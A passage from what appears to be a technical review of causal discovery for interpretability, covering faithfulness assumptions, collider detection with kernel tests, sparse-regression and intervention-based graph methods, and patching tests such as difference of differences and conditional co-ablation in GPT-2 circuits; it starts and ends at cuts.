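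The violation disappears when the inputs are unbalanced. If X and Y are independent and each fires on 1% of tokens, and Z fires when exactly one of them does, the correlation between X and Z is 0.70. This is because Z equals X on the 99% of tokens where Y is inactive. Most SAE latents are this sparse, so an exclusive-or between two of them will usually show up in pairwise tests. The risk of missing one is greater for neurons and other features that are active about half the time, and for toy tasks in which researchers sample the inputs evenly.

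### A weaker assumption that allows for pairs

Marx and colleagues propose a weaker form of adjacency faithfulness that covers the exclusive-or. Two variables are *1-associated* if they remain dependent no matter which other variables we condition on. A variable Z is *2-associated* with a pair {X, Y} if, for every set S of other recorded variables, every two of X, Y and Z are dependent given the third and S. The 2-association is strict if Z is not 1-associated with X or Y.

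*2-adjacency faithfulness* then requires that, whenever an edge joins X and Z, X is either 1-associated with Z or strictly 2-associated with a pair that includes Z. The other member of the pair must come from X's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, children and children's other parents. In the exclusive-or, X and Z are independent but become dependent once we know Y, so the assumption holds. When adjacency faithfulness holds, there are no strict 2-associations and the two assumptions are the same.

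Marx and colleagues prove that any three variables with a 2-association contain a collider, assuming only the causal Markov condition and causal sufficiency. If the order of the variables is known, the collider is the last one, Z. The Markov condition makes Z independent of all earlier variables given its parents. If X were not a parent of Z, then Z would be independent of X given Y and Z's parents, which a 2-association rules out. The same reasoning applies to Y, so the graph contains X → Z ← Y.

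Which variable is the effect of the other two cannot be determined from the data alone. In the exclusive-or, any two variables determine the third in the same way, so the joint distribution is symmetric in all three. The graphs X → Z ← Y, X → Y ← Z and Y → X ← Z therefore fit equally well. Graphs with a third edge also fit, and excluding them requires the further assumption that the true graph has no unnecessary edges.

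In other fields, researchers need a fourth variable to break this symmetry. In Marx and colleagues' example, Z is a noisy version of "exactly one of X and Y is on, and W is on". W and X are independent given Z, but dependent given both Y and Z. Because no edge joins W to X or Y, this pattern identifies Z as the collider. The method fails if W affects X or Y instead of Z.

*2-orientation faithfulness* is the assumption that such patterns appear whenever the graph implies them. It concerns two groups, each a single variable or a pair that is a cause or effect of Z, with no edges between the groups. If every variable in both groups points to Z, a variable in one group must be dependent on a variable in the other given any set that contains Z and the groups' remaining variables. Otherwise, the two variables must be dependent given any set that contains the groups' remaining variables but not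 Z. Marx and colleagues show that researchers cannot always detect failures of this assumption, because it may be unclear whether an edge joins variables in different groups.

Orienting a single triple in a network requires neither the fourth variable nor this assumption, because the order of computation is known and the variable computed last must be the collider.

The theorem's conditions are still demanding for activations. A 2-association has to persist after conditioning on every set of other recorded variables, and none can persist if one of those sets determines X. The researcher therefore has to record few variables. That makes unrecorded common causes more likely, and these can be mistaken for a collider.

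### What remains hidden

Even a search over all pairs of possible parents can miss some faithfulness violations. Suppose three independent features are each active half the time, and Z is their parity, active when an odd number of them are. Any three of these four variables are mutually independent, so only a test of all four together can find the dependence. With a shortlist of 50 candidate parents, this requires testing 19,600 sets of three instead of 1,225 pairs. As with the exclusive-or, sparse features largely avoid the problem because they are active much less than half the time.

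2-adjacency faithfulness only partly covers cancelling paths. If X affects Z directly and also through a chain of two intermediate features, the assumption may reveal the cancellation. If there is only one intermediate feature, M, it does not, because the data look as if M were a collider. Layer order can rule out that collider, as long as the researcher has recorded M and no hidden feature affects both M and Z.

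No version of faithfulness that relies on dependence in the data can make a constant feature's edges detectable. A unit that never fires has no association with any variable or pair of variables, and neither does a parent whose influence begins outside the observed range. Detecting their edges requires different inputs or an intervention.

Marx and colleagues conjecture that a different principle, frugality, could detect some structures that involve more than three variables. Frugality means choosing the graph with the fewest edges among those that satisfy the Markov condition. This normally requires comparing every possible ordering of the variables, which takes a lot of computation, but in a network the order is already known. We then only need to find the smallest set of earlier features such that conditioning on it makes Z independent of the others. If Z is the parity of three features,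 that set contains all three, even though Z is independent of each feature and each pair. Finding the set requires conditional tests on larger sets of features, which need more data and again run into the problem of constant activations.

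## Published attempts to learn graphs from activations

No published study appears to have run a Lancaster test, or any other kernel test for V-structures, on the internal features of a trained network. Sejdinovic et al. and Rubenstein et al. evaluated such tests on simulated data and exchange rates.

Researchers have learned other kinds of graph from activations, attention and weights. Most call the arrows causal but mean different things by them, and few of these graphs can be checked against a known answer. These checks matter because Guo and colleagues' proof about observational scores applies to anything computed from the distribution of activations, including a learned graph. Such a graph doesn't support definite conclusions about interventions without further assumptions or an outside check.

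### Early graphs over tokens, weights and channels

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) uses the most similar method. It runs constraint-based discovery, the family of algorithms that includes PC, on a transformer's attention weights. It learns a separate graph for each input, with the input's tokens as nodes.

An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. Row $i$ of a matrix $A$ holds the weights for token $i$. If these vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the outputs have covariance matrix $C = AA^\top$. Rohekar and colleagues compute $C$ from the deepest attention layer, convert it to partial correlations, and pass these to an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The method needs one forward pass and no kernel, but it assumes the Markov condition,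 faithfulness and a linear Gaussian model.

For example, suppose tokens 1 and 2 attend mostly to themselves, and token 3 attends mostly to those two:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Tokens 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.11, and each has a correlation of 0.74 with token 3. Given token 3, the correlation between tokens 1 and 2 is −0.98. This is almost the pattern of a collider at token 3, but never exactly, because all the attention weights are positive, so every entry of $AA^\top$ is positive and no two tokens are ever uncorrelated. The algorithm can report a collider only if its cutoff treats 0.11 as zero. Even then, the collider shows that one token's representation draws on two others, but doesn't identify the features involved. Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to explain the outputs of models for sentiment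 classification and recommendation.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) builds a graph from the weights alone, drawing an arrow for every non-zero weight in a feedforward network. It proves that two inputs can interact in the output only if some hidden unit descends from both. The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, so if no unit depended on both inputs, the output would be the sum of one part that doesn't depend on the first input and another that doesn't depend on the second. This result concerns joint determination in the stronger sense. Inputs that share a descendant usually do interact, but not when later layers cancel an interaction that earlier layers created. In a transformer, the criterion would rule out very few interactions, because few of the virtual weights are exactly zero.

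In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) built graphs of image classifiers by intervening on the weights. The nodes are neurons and convolution channels. They started from the output for one class, cut each earlier node's connections to it, and measured how the class score changed over many images. If the score fell significantly at the 5% level, they repeated the procedure one layer further back with that node as the target.

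To check the method, they repeated it while weakening the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them. In the published version, 98–100% of the nodes appeared in every run, across four architectures. The graphs are stable, but stability is a weak check on a deterministic network because, with enough images, a significance test will detect any non-zero average effect run after run. The procedure also tests one parent at a time, so it cannot show that two parents act jointly.

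### Sparse regression in computation order

The nearest observational method is CircuitLasso, by Yin and colleagues. From a matrix $X$ of stored activations, it predicts each component from all the earlier ones by solving

$$\min_A \; \|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

Entries of $A$ that would let a later component affect an earlier one are fixed at zero. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of the remaining entries to exactly zero. Each nonzero entry is an edge in the graph.

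In a standard linear causal model, the part of a variable that its parents don't predict is independent noise. Yin and colleagues state that, because activations are deterministic, their residual is instead linearisation error, the gap between what the network computes and the best linear prediction of it. They do not assume that this error is independent of the parents. They aim to recover a "dependency skeleton", a sparse map of which components predict which, and do not rely on the theorems that would guarantee recovery of the true graph.

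They argue that a real dependence will generically give a non-zero coefficient. This is the measure-zero argument again. A balanced exclusive-or is still an exception, because the best linear prediction of Z gives both parents a coefficient of zero. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso, which uses kernels or small networks instead of linear functions, could in principle find these parents. Even when the linear version finds two parents, it supports joint determination only in the weaker sense, because both sums and conjunctions produce two non-zero coefficients.

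Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers whose circuits are known. They used its 16 main synthetic cases and one real circuit, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Each node is a whole location in the network, such as the output of an attention or MLP module, and its activation is averaged over tokens. A graph's error is the number of edges it misses plus the number it wrongly adds. They compared the method with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-ig, which averages those gradients along a path between two inputs.

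The first two columns of the table are averages over all 17 circuits. The last two are sums of the published results for the 16 synthetic circuits, which contain 53 edges in total.

| Method | Graph error | Run time | True edges found | False edges added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 17 | 14 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 27 | 9 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 23 | 7 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s | no breakdown | no breakdown |

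Linear CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. But these circuits are small. On the synthetic ones, the average error is 2.4 for CircuitLasso, 2.2 for EAP-ig and 3.1 for EAP, while returning no edges would give 3.3. All three methods therefore improve on an empty graph by about one edge or less.

Missing edges are a particular problem when looking for joint causes, because a collider with one edge missing looks like an ordinary arrow. Nine of the synthetic circuits have exactly two edges, and none of the three methods with a published breakdown found both edges in any of them. Yin and colleagues consider false edges worse than missing ones in practice, and their method's penalty reflects this.

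Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 latents in each of 12 layers, using 8,551 sentences from a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical examples. They found a latent in layer 9 that merges the concepts of two latents in layer 8, which is perhaps the closest published counterpart to a collider between language-model features. They did not intervene on this pair specifically. They removed features of the learned circuit from the model and found that the circuit accounted for the model's grammaticality judgements about as well as one found by an intervention-based method. They also removed individual edges, but only from the fitted regression.

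Some of the edges clearly come from co-occurrence in the data. For example, a latent for "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 has an edge to a latent for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and attribute it to sentences that contain both. Their averaging makes such edges more likely because it treats words at different positions in a sentence as simultaneous. The graph also joins only consecutive layers, so it leaves out parents more than one layer back.

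### Arrows between features of one layer

Several recent methods draw arrows between features in the same layer. These features cannot cause one another, because the network computes them in parallel, but the arrows may describe something real, such as how concepts occur together in text.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learned features for one layer of Pythia-160M together with two graphs. One joins features at the same token, and the other joins features at different tokens up to 20 positions apart:

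$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{20} \sum_j B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

They prove that the features and graphs can be identified from activations under assumptions that include sparse relations, an acyclic same-token graph and independent noise $\epsilon$. There is little reason to expect the noise terms of features at the same position to be independent, because those features all respond to the same new token. Each new token does, however, supply fresh variation, which most graphs of activations lack.

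In simulations with up to 1,024 dimensions, the learned features had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. The check on real activations used text with an obvious pattern, such as court decisions in which "appeals" tends to precede "affirmed". The coefficient for the expected pair of features was 19.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE latents. This confirms that the method finds regularities in text, but not whether the model uses one feature to compute the other. For example, another edge runs from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, but in text that people wrote, that order comes from the writers.

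Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) claim in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* to have measured causal influence. They trained an SAE with 256 latents on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, averaging the activations over each prompt, and kept the 64 that were active most often. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they fitted a linear model with a penalty on cycles to 300 examples. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 edges. Their "causal fidelity score" compares the effect of ablating latents with many outgoing edges to that of ablating random ones. It averaged 5.65 for the learned graphs and 1.03 for a random baseline.

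The equations show that these ablations take place inside the fitted model. Let $c_{ni}$ be the value of latent $i$ on example $n$, and $W_{ij}$ the fitted weight from latent $i$ to latent $j$. The model predicts latent $j$ as $\sum_i c_{ni}W_{ij}$. To ablate latent $i$, Meherab and colleagues set $c_{ni}$ to zero and add up the changes in these predictions, averaged over the set $D_i$ of latents to which $i$ has a weight above 0.01. Only one term of each prediction changes, so the effect simplifies to

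$$\Delta_i = \left(\sum_n |c_{ni}|\right) \times \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i} W_{ij}$$

This is the latent's total activation multiplied by its average outgoing weight. The calculation does not use GPT-2, and no result of the ablation could contradict the graph. The evaluation used the same examples as the fitting.

The comparison with random latents may also inflate the score. The score divides the effect of a well-connected latent by the effect of a random one, with a minimum denominator of 0.001, and caps each ratio at 10. Meherab and colleagues note that random latents often have no outgoing edges, which makes the denominator nearly zero and raises the ratio to the cap. If half of the random latents had no outgoing edges and the other half had exactly the same effect as the well-connected ones, the average ratio would be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, close to the reported score. Meherab and colleagues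 treat the score as a lower bound because of the cap, but they also suggest a cleaner comparison that samples only random latents with outgoing edges, and this could lower the score considerably.

The random baseline cannot confirm that the score is well calibrated. Its value is 1.032 on all three datasets even though the graphs differ, and Meherab and colleagues describe it as near 1 by construction.

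The directions of the edges are also doubtful. Yin and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Reisach and others that methods of this type can recover the order of simulated variables from their variances alone, and that simply sorting the variables by variance often works equally well. CircuitLasso avoids this problem by taking the order from the network. But the network gives no order for latents within one layer, and a latent's variance depends partly on how the SAE happens to scale it.

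Shen and colleagues use the word "parent" in a different sense. Their Adaptive Graph SAE learns features and a graph over them together, and each "child" feature gets a whole set of parents at once. A candidate set competes with the empty set, with its own subsets and with rival sets. To win, it has to meet two main conditions. All the parents must be active on most of the tokens where the child is active, and their combined contribution to the reconstructed activation must resemble the child's:

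$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p} z_p d_p\|^2 \,\middle|\, \text{child active}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|z_c d_c\|^2 \,\middle|\, \text{child active}\right]}$$

Here $z$ is a feature's value and $d$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A third condition requires the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes copies.

These conditions identify broader concepts. One child in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B responds to references to an appellant, the party who brings an appeal. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to forms of the word "appeal" and to parties in a lawsuit. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. The SAE computes all four features from the same activation vector, so the child is not computed from its parents, even though the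 counts resemble those of a conjunction. The overlap comes from the features' meanings, since a reference to an appellant is also a reference to a party and to an appeal.

Real causes can fail the same conditions. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. Both coins are causes of the ringing, but they land heads together in only a third of the rings, so the pair would fail any coverage threshold above one third.

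On a toy model with 24 features, the method recovered every parent set and rejected all 32 false candidates, but the toy model was built with the method's own notion of a parent, in which a child can activate only if all its parents do. On Gemma, Shen and colleagues checked whether the relations held on new text, whether the child added information, and whether a language model judged the relation meaningful. About 70% of a sample of relations passed all three checks. They also found that adding or removing individual features changed the model's output more than with a standard SAE, but those experiments don't test the arrows between features. Training also adjusts the features to fit the graph, so the graph partly describes a structure that the method imposed.

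Comparing whole sets of candidate parents is still relevant to finding colliders. With the features kept fixed, Shen and colleagues found that 35% of relations with several parents held up on new text when they chose each parent separately, and 66% when they chose complete sets. Two parents that matter mainly in combination are easy to miss when each is considered alone, as the exclusive-or example showed for causes.

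### Backward arrows in a network with known weights

An intervention can also produce arrows that the network does not contain. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies small networks that sort points in a square into four quadrants. The nodes are hidden neurons. To suppress a neuron, Bleher moves the input point until the neuron's activation reaches zero, choosing the smallest movement at each step, and lets the network compute everything else from the new point. This keeps every activation within the range that real inputs can produce. If another neuron's value changes reliably across 128 inputs, Bleher draws an arrow to it from the suppressed neuron.

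Bleher built one network by hand. Its first layer has four neurons, which respond to $x > 0$, $y > 0$, $x < 0$ and $y < 0$. Call their activations $X$, $Y$, $X'$ and $Y'$. The second layer has one neuron for each quadrant, and the one for the top right computes

$$Z = \max(0,\; X + Y - 1.25X' - 1.25Y')$$

For inputs from this quadrant, the method finds ten arrows, but only four (40%) follow a direct connection in the network. All ten can be worked out from the network's weights. These four run forward, from X and Y to Z and from each of X and Y to the neuron for a neighbouring quadrant. Two more run within the second layer, from Z to the neurons for the two neighbouring quadrants. The other four run backwards, from Z to each of the first-layer neurons.

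The backward arrows appear because silencing Z requires moving the point out of its quadrant. This move lowers X and Y, and switches on X′ or Y′ once the point crosses a boundary. An arrow from Z to X therefore means input changes that silence Z also lower X, which is true even though Z has no effect on X.

Bleher's method also looks for joint effects by suppressing two neurons together and observing a third, but only if it has already found an arrow between the first two. X and Y can vary separately, so no arrow joins them, and the method never tests whether they jointly affect Z. Bleher acknowledges that it misses this conjunction. It therefore skips the pairs that a V-structure test looks for. When it does test a pair, it checks only that joint suppression has some effect, without comparing that effect with the effects of suppressing each neuron alone.

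Bleher also ran the method on networks with random weights as a control. Their graphs had about as many arrows and joint effects as those of trained networks, and in one architecture five of the twelve random networks gave larger graphs than their trained counterparts. A count of colliders would need the same control before anyone attributed it to training.

The handcrafted network would be a good first trial for a kernel test because the correct answer is known. If a researcher draws points uniformly from the square, $x$ and $y$ are independent, and so are X and Y. Z fires on every point where X and Y are both active, on 40% of points where exactly one is, and on none where neither is. The probability that Z fires is therefore not a function of X plus a function of Y, because that would require 1 + 0 to equal 0.4 + 0.4. The Lancaster measure is non-zero, and a test that used only whether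 each neuron fires would need about 800 points to detect the interaction 80% of the time.

In the same network, X and X′ are both parents of Z, but the test would miss this pair. They depend on the same coordinate and are never active together, so they would fail the independence check. Conditioning on $x$ would not help, because it fixes the values of both. The independence check would also rule out Y and Y′. All six pairs of first-layer neurons jointly affect Z, but the test can find only four.

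InterpBench would be a harder test because its models have attention layers and vector-valued nodes. Its known edges can confirm that two components both affect a third, but not whether those two interact. The prompts would also have to leave the two components independent or supply a common cause to condition on.

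## Checking a candidate collider by intervention

Hidden common causes can produce the same pattern in recorded activations as a collider, even when neither X nor Y affects Z. Patching tests both effects directly by overwriting X and Y and recording Z.

If X is a neuron, overwriting it means replacing one number. If X is an SAE latent with value x and decoder direction $d_X$, the researcher adds $(x'-x)\,d_X$ to the activation vector to give X the value x′. The rest of the vector stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats both as one operation, replacing the activation within a subspace. The directions of two latents may overlap, so changing X can also change the Y signal that later layers receive. The researcher can check whether Y has changed by encoding the patched vector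 with the SAE again.

### The two-by-two test

On a given input, let x and y be the original values of X and Y, and let x′ and y′ be replacements, such as their values on another input. Four runs cover the combinations. The difference of differences is

$$D = \big[Z(x',y') - Z(x,y')\big] - \big[Z(x',y) - Z(x,y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing X when Y has its replacement value, and the second is the same effect when Y has its original value. The table shows this calculation for three features with binary parents, where 0 is the original value and 1 is the replacement.

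| X | Y | Z = X + Y | Z = ReLU(X + Y − 1) | Z = max(X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | **D** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

X and Y both affect Z in all three columns, so they jointly determine it in the weaker sense. For the sum, X has the same effect whatever Y is, and D is 0. For the other two, the effect of X depends on Y, so X and Y jointly determine Z in the stronger sense. The Lancaster test cannot distinguish between the two senses.

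A zero D applies only to the values tested. If X and Y move between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, ReLU(X + Y − 1) takes the values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and D is 0 because all four runs are above the ReLU's threshold. D also depends on where the researcher reads Z. Before the ReLU, Z is X + Y − 1, so D is 0 for any values of X and Y. To test a claim about when Z fires, the researcher therefore has to read Z after the activation function.

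Averaging D over inputs can hide an interaction because positive and negative values cancel. If Z = XY and both parents take values of +1 and −1, flipping both gives D = 4 on inputs where they were initially equal and −4 where they were opposite. Always subtracting the result at a parent's low value from the result at its high value, instead of the original from the replacement, avoids this cancellation.

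If Y comes later than X, the researcher has to set both X and Y on every run, even when they keep their original values. Suppose Y copies X, Z copies Y, and all three start at 0. Setting X to 1 and leaving Y free makes Z equal 1. Setting Y to 1, or setting both to 1, also makes Z equal 1, so D is −1 even though nothing in this chain interacts. If the researcher holds Y at 0 while changing X, Z stays at 0 and D is 0.

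In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found this kind of serial dependence in GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. They tested 36 pairs, each with one earlier head and one head that relies on information from earlier heads. In every pair, ablating one head made the other's effect smaller.

They also used the difference of differences, D, to compare two common ways of patching a single component. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. The gap between the two results equals D, with the rest of the model as Y. When paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 Small's attention heads (rank correlation 0.996). On the indirect-object task, where the prompts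 were less similar, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Interactions are therefore common in real models, and their measured size depends on how far the replacement values are from the originals.

The same quantity was practically zero in 99 of the 129 compiled programs in InterpBench's repository, so those programs are poorly suited to practising the detection of joint determination in the stronger sense.

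An interaction is more convincing if it predicts the effects of combined interventions that the researcher did not use to estimate it. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applied this check to ten rows of the feed-forward layers in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. A model with pairwise terms predicted held-out interventions better than a flexible additive model did in all 100 re-splits of the data. The pairwise model's largest interaction term was the one that direct joint ablation had found.

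### Randomising X and Y

Four runs test one pair of values on one input. To test many pairs and inputs, the researcher can draw x from the recorded values of X and, separately, y from those of Y, set X and Y to these values while the network runs on a randomly chosen input, and record Z. Each repetition gives one row of data. X and Y are independent in these rows because the researcher drew their values separately. They are also independent of everything earlier in the network, including the shared inputs that confound recorded activations.

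Randomisation restores the premise of the kernel test without a conditioning set. In the earlier example with three fair inputs, the test worked only when conditioning on exactly the shared input U₂. After randomisation, X and Y are uncorrelated and the third central moment of X, Y and Z = XY is 1/4, so the Lancaster test can detect the collider. Z′, which switches on when X = 2 regardless of Y, is now statistically independent of Y.

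Randomisation also allows a simpler test of the weaker sense. The researcher uses HSIC to test whether X is independent of the pair (Y, Z). Since X is independent of Y by design, any dependence means that X affects Z for some values of Y. The researcher then repeats the test with X and Y swapped. If both tests reject independence, both features affect Z. With enough data, this works even for the exclusive-or and for the collider with probabilities 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.3Y, which the Lancaster test misses.

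Patching also makes sparse features easier to test. The researcher can make each feature fire on half of the runs, so 400 runs give about a hundred joint firings. Getting that many from recorded text takes a million tokens when each feature fires on 1% of them.

The researcher can measure the stronger sense by splitting the variance of Z on a fixed input into parts due to X alone, Y alone and their interaction. When both parents are binary and each is active half the time, the interaction accounts for none of the variance of a sum, one third of the variance of a conjunction and all of the variance of an exclusive-or. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does this for a model's behaviour with many SAE latents at once. It keeps random subsets of the latents, fits the measured responses, and proves that the variance an additive fit leaves unexplained is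 exactly the share due to interactions, provided that the subsets are independent samples.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses designed combinations of interventions to look for a few important terms among many. One simulation had 64 components, giving 2,080 possible single and pairwise terms, of which only four were non-zero. One of the four was a pair whose members had no individual effect. A method that included pairwise terms recovered the response, while methods without them explained less than half of the variance in held-out data. By a standard rule of thumb, about 25 measurements are enough for four non-zero terms. So few measurements are enough only when few terms are non-zero, which nobody can guarantee for a given Z.

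### What patching leaves open

Drawing X and Y separately can produce combinations that never occur in real text. For example, the latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" are never active on the same token. If Z fires whenever either is active, activating both gives D = −1, but this interaction never affects how the network processes real text. A researcher who wants to describe the network's normal behaviour should also report D for combinations that occur in the data.

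The result also depends on the replacement value. Zero is a normal value for an SAE latent, which is inactive on most tokens, but may be unusual for a neuron. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that conclusions from a sample of replacement values may not hold for values in between. Their method proves that a circuit behaves as claimed over a continuous range of values, but they tested it on vision models of the kind used in verification benchmarks, not on language models.

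Patching also does not show where an interaction arises. Suppose an intermediate feature M computes the conjunction of X and Y, and Z copies M. The two-by-two test gives D = 1 at Z, although X and Y are combined at M. Holding M at its original value makes D zero, which reveals M's role, but the researcher can do this only if they have recorded M. Holding intermediate features fixed can also reveal an effect that is hidden because opposing paths cancel out.

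Finally, a patching result is an average over a set of tests, so a value of D measured on 200 prompts about wars may not hold for other text. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes this set as part of the claim, including the prompt pairs and, if the researcher samples components, the rule for choosing them.

### Redundant parents and conditional co-ablation

Researchers often remove one component at a time, which misses redundant parents. In the last column of the table, Z fires if either X or Y does. When both are active, removing just one of them doesn't change Z, so a search over single ablations would discard both.

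Removing one component at a time can also make unnecessary components look essential. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit that computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone changes the output, but removing both leaves it correct.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for redundant components by measuring the effect of ablating each candidate in the intact model and again after removing the primary components. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows. With one primary component and one candidate, the change in effect is the difference of differences, apart from its sign. They prove that, with a larger primary set, this change is the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and members of that set, including interactions among three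 or more components. The method therefore captures all of these interactions without testing every subset.

They also prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model cannot always do this job. Let q be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is not, let b be the activity of a backup, and let the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

When q = 1, the output does not depend on b, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. The same is true of an equally active component that does nothing, so these tests can distinguish the two only when q = 0.

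Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. When a prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, three "name-mover" heads help the model answer "Mary". Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads, called backups, compensate. Earlier research had identified eight backups. Gong and colleagues ranked 141 candidate heads, using 96 prompts and zero as the replacement value. They then computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

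| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| The same, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

The last row addresses a possible artefact. Removing three heads changes how normalisation rescales the residual stream, which alters the apparent contribution of every other head. Gong and colleagues recorded the scale in the intact model and reused it in the ablated runs. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore obscured the signal rather than created it. Rescaling can also make two otherwise unrelated features appear to interact, so a two-by-two test on Z is worth running with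 normalisation both free and frozen.

Another control tested whether removing any three heads would have the same effect. It used the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the shift in output. With these as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40. Replacing activations with means or random samples instead of zeros gave AUCs between 0.961 and 0.974.

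The result is less clear-cut than the AUC suggests, since only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three documented backups had about the same effect whether or not the name-movers were ablated. They took replacement activations from prompts with other names and measured only the preference for the correct name, whereas Gong and colleagues measured the whole output distribution. Whether a head counts as a backup may depend on such choices.

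A purely observational score did almost as well at finding the documented heads. Ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlated with that of the name-movers gave an AUC of 0.93. But knocking out its top eight heads along with the name-movers changed the model's preference by an amount 1.79 away from the effect of knocking out the real backups, compared with 0.99 for conditional co-ablation's top eight and 1.24 for random heads. Correlation found components that work in the same contexts but was a poor guide to what they do, so it makes sense to use observational tests for screening and interventions for confirmation.

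### Graphs from interventions alone

In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) go further and learn the graph itself from interventions, with conditional independence tests as an optional refinement afterwards. Their assumption, *intervention-immediacy faithfulness*, allows cancelling paths, which ordinary faithfulness rules out. It requires an intervention on A to change the distribution of C only when A → C is the sole directed path from A to C, either in the full graph or after the researcher fixes some other variables.

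Their algorithm first intervenes on each variable and records which others change. If A changes B and B changes C, it also lists A as a possible cause of C, even if changing A did not change C. It then tests each possible arrow by fixing the other candidate parents and intervening again. In the earlier linear example of exact cancellation, X changes M and M changes Z, so the algorithm lists X as a possible cause of Z. It keeps the arrow from X to Z because X changes Z when M is fixed.

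In linear models, this assumption fails only when a single arrow is too weak. In the earlier graph, one variable affects another through eight intermediate ones, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For λ = 0.01, at least one of the 16 arrows has an absolute weight below λ in about 15% of cases. Uhler and colleagues' bound on the failure rate for ordinary strong faithfulness was over 99.9%, though their λ is a threshold on correlations and this one is a threshold on effects.

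In simulations with ten variables and about 25 arrows, the unrestricted version made about four errors per graph when the interventions were strong. Under cancellation, the two methods that relied on independence tests made roughly 15 to 19 errors. The unrestricted version lost its advantage when interventions shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of its noise.

Mazaheri and colleagues still assume an acyclic graph, no hidden common causes, and interventions that completely override a variable's usual causes. The forward pass is acyclic, and patching completely overrides a variable's usual causes. For n variables, the algorithm needs on the order of n² interventions, some of which fix several variables at once. Knowing the order of computation helps, because a researcher interested only in Z then needs to test only the arrows into Z.

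Their assumption also fails for the matching bell. Setting the first coin to heads leaves the bell ringing half the time, because the second coin is still fair. The same is true for setting the second coin, so the first stage finds no effects and the algorithm returns an empty graph, as PC does. In a network, the researcher can avoid this by rerunning the same input with only X changed. Z then flips on every input, even though it still fires on half of them overall.

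### Matching the claim to the evidence

Comparing the same input with and without a change answers a different question from comparing averages. Joshi and colleagues, following Pearl, distinguish three levels of claim. Observations support claims about association, such as that a layer's activations predict refusal. Interventions support claims that changing those activations changes the refusal rate under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as that a specified change would have made the model refuse this prompt, and the researcher must state what stays fixed.

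For a candidate collider, the levels look like this:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Kernel tests on recorded activations | X, Y and Z have the dependences expected of a collider; X and Y cause Z only if the Markov condition, faithfulness and sufficiency hold |
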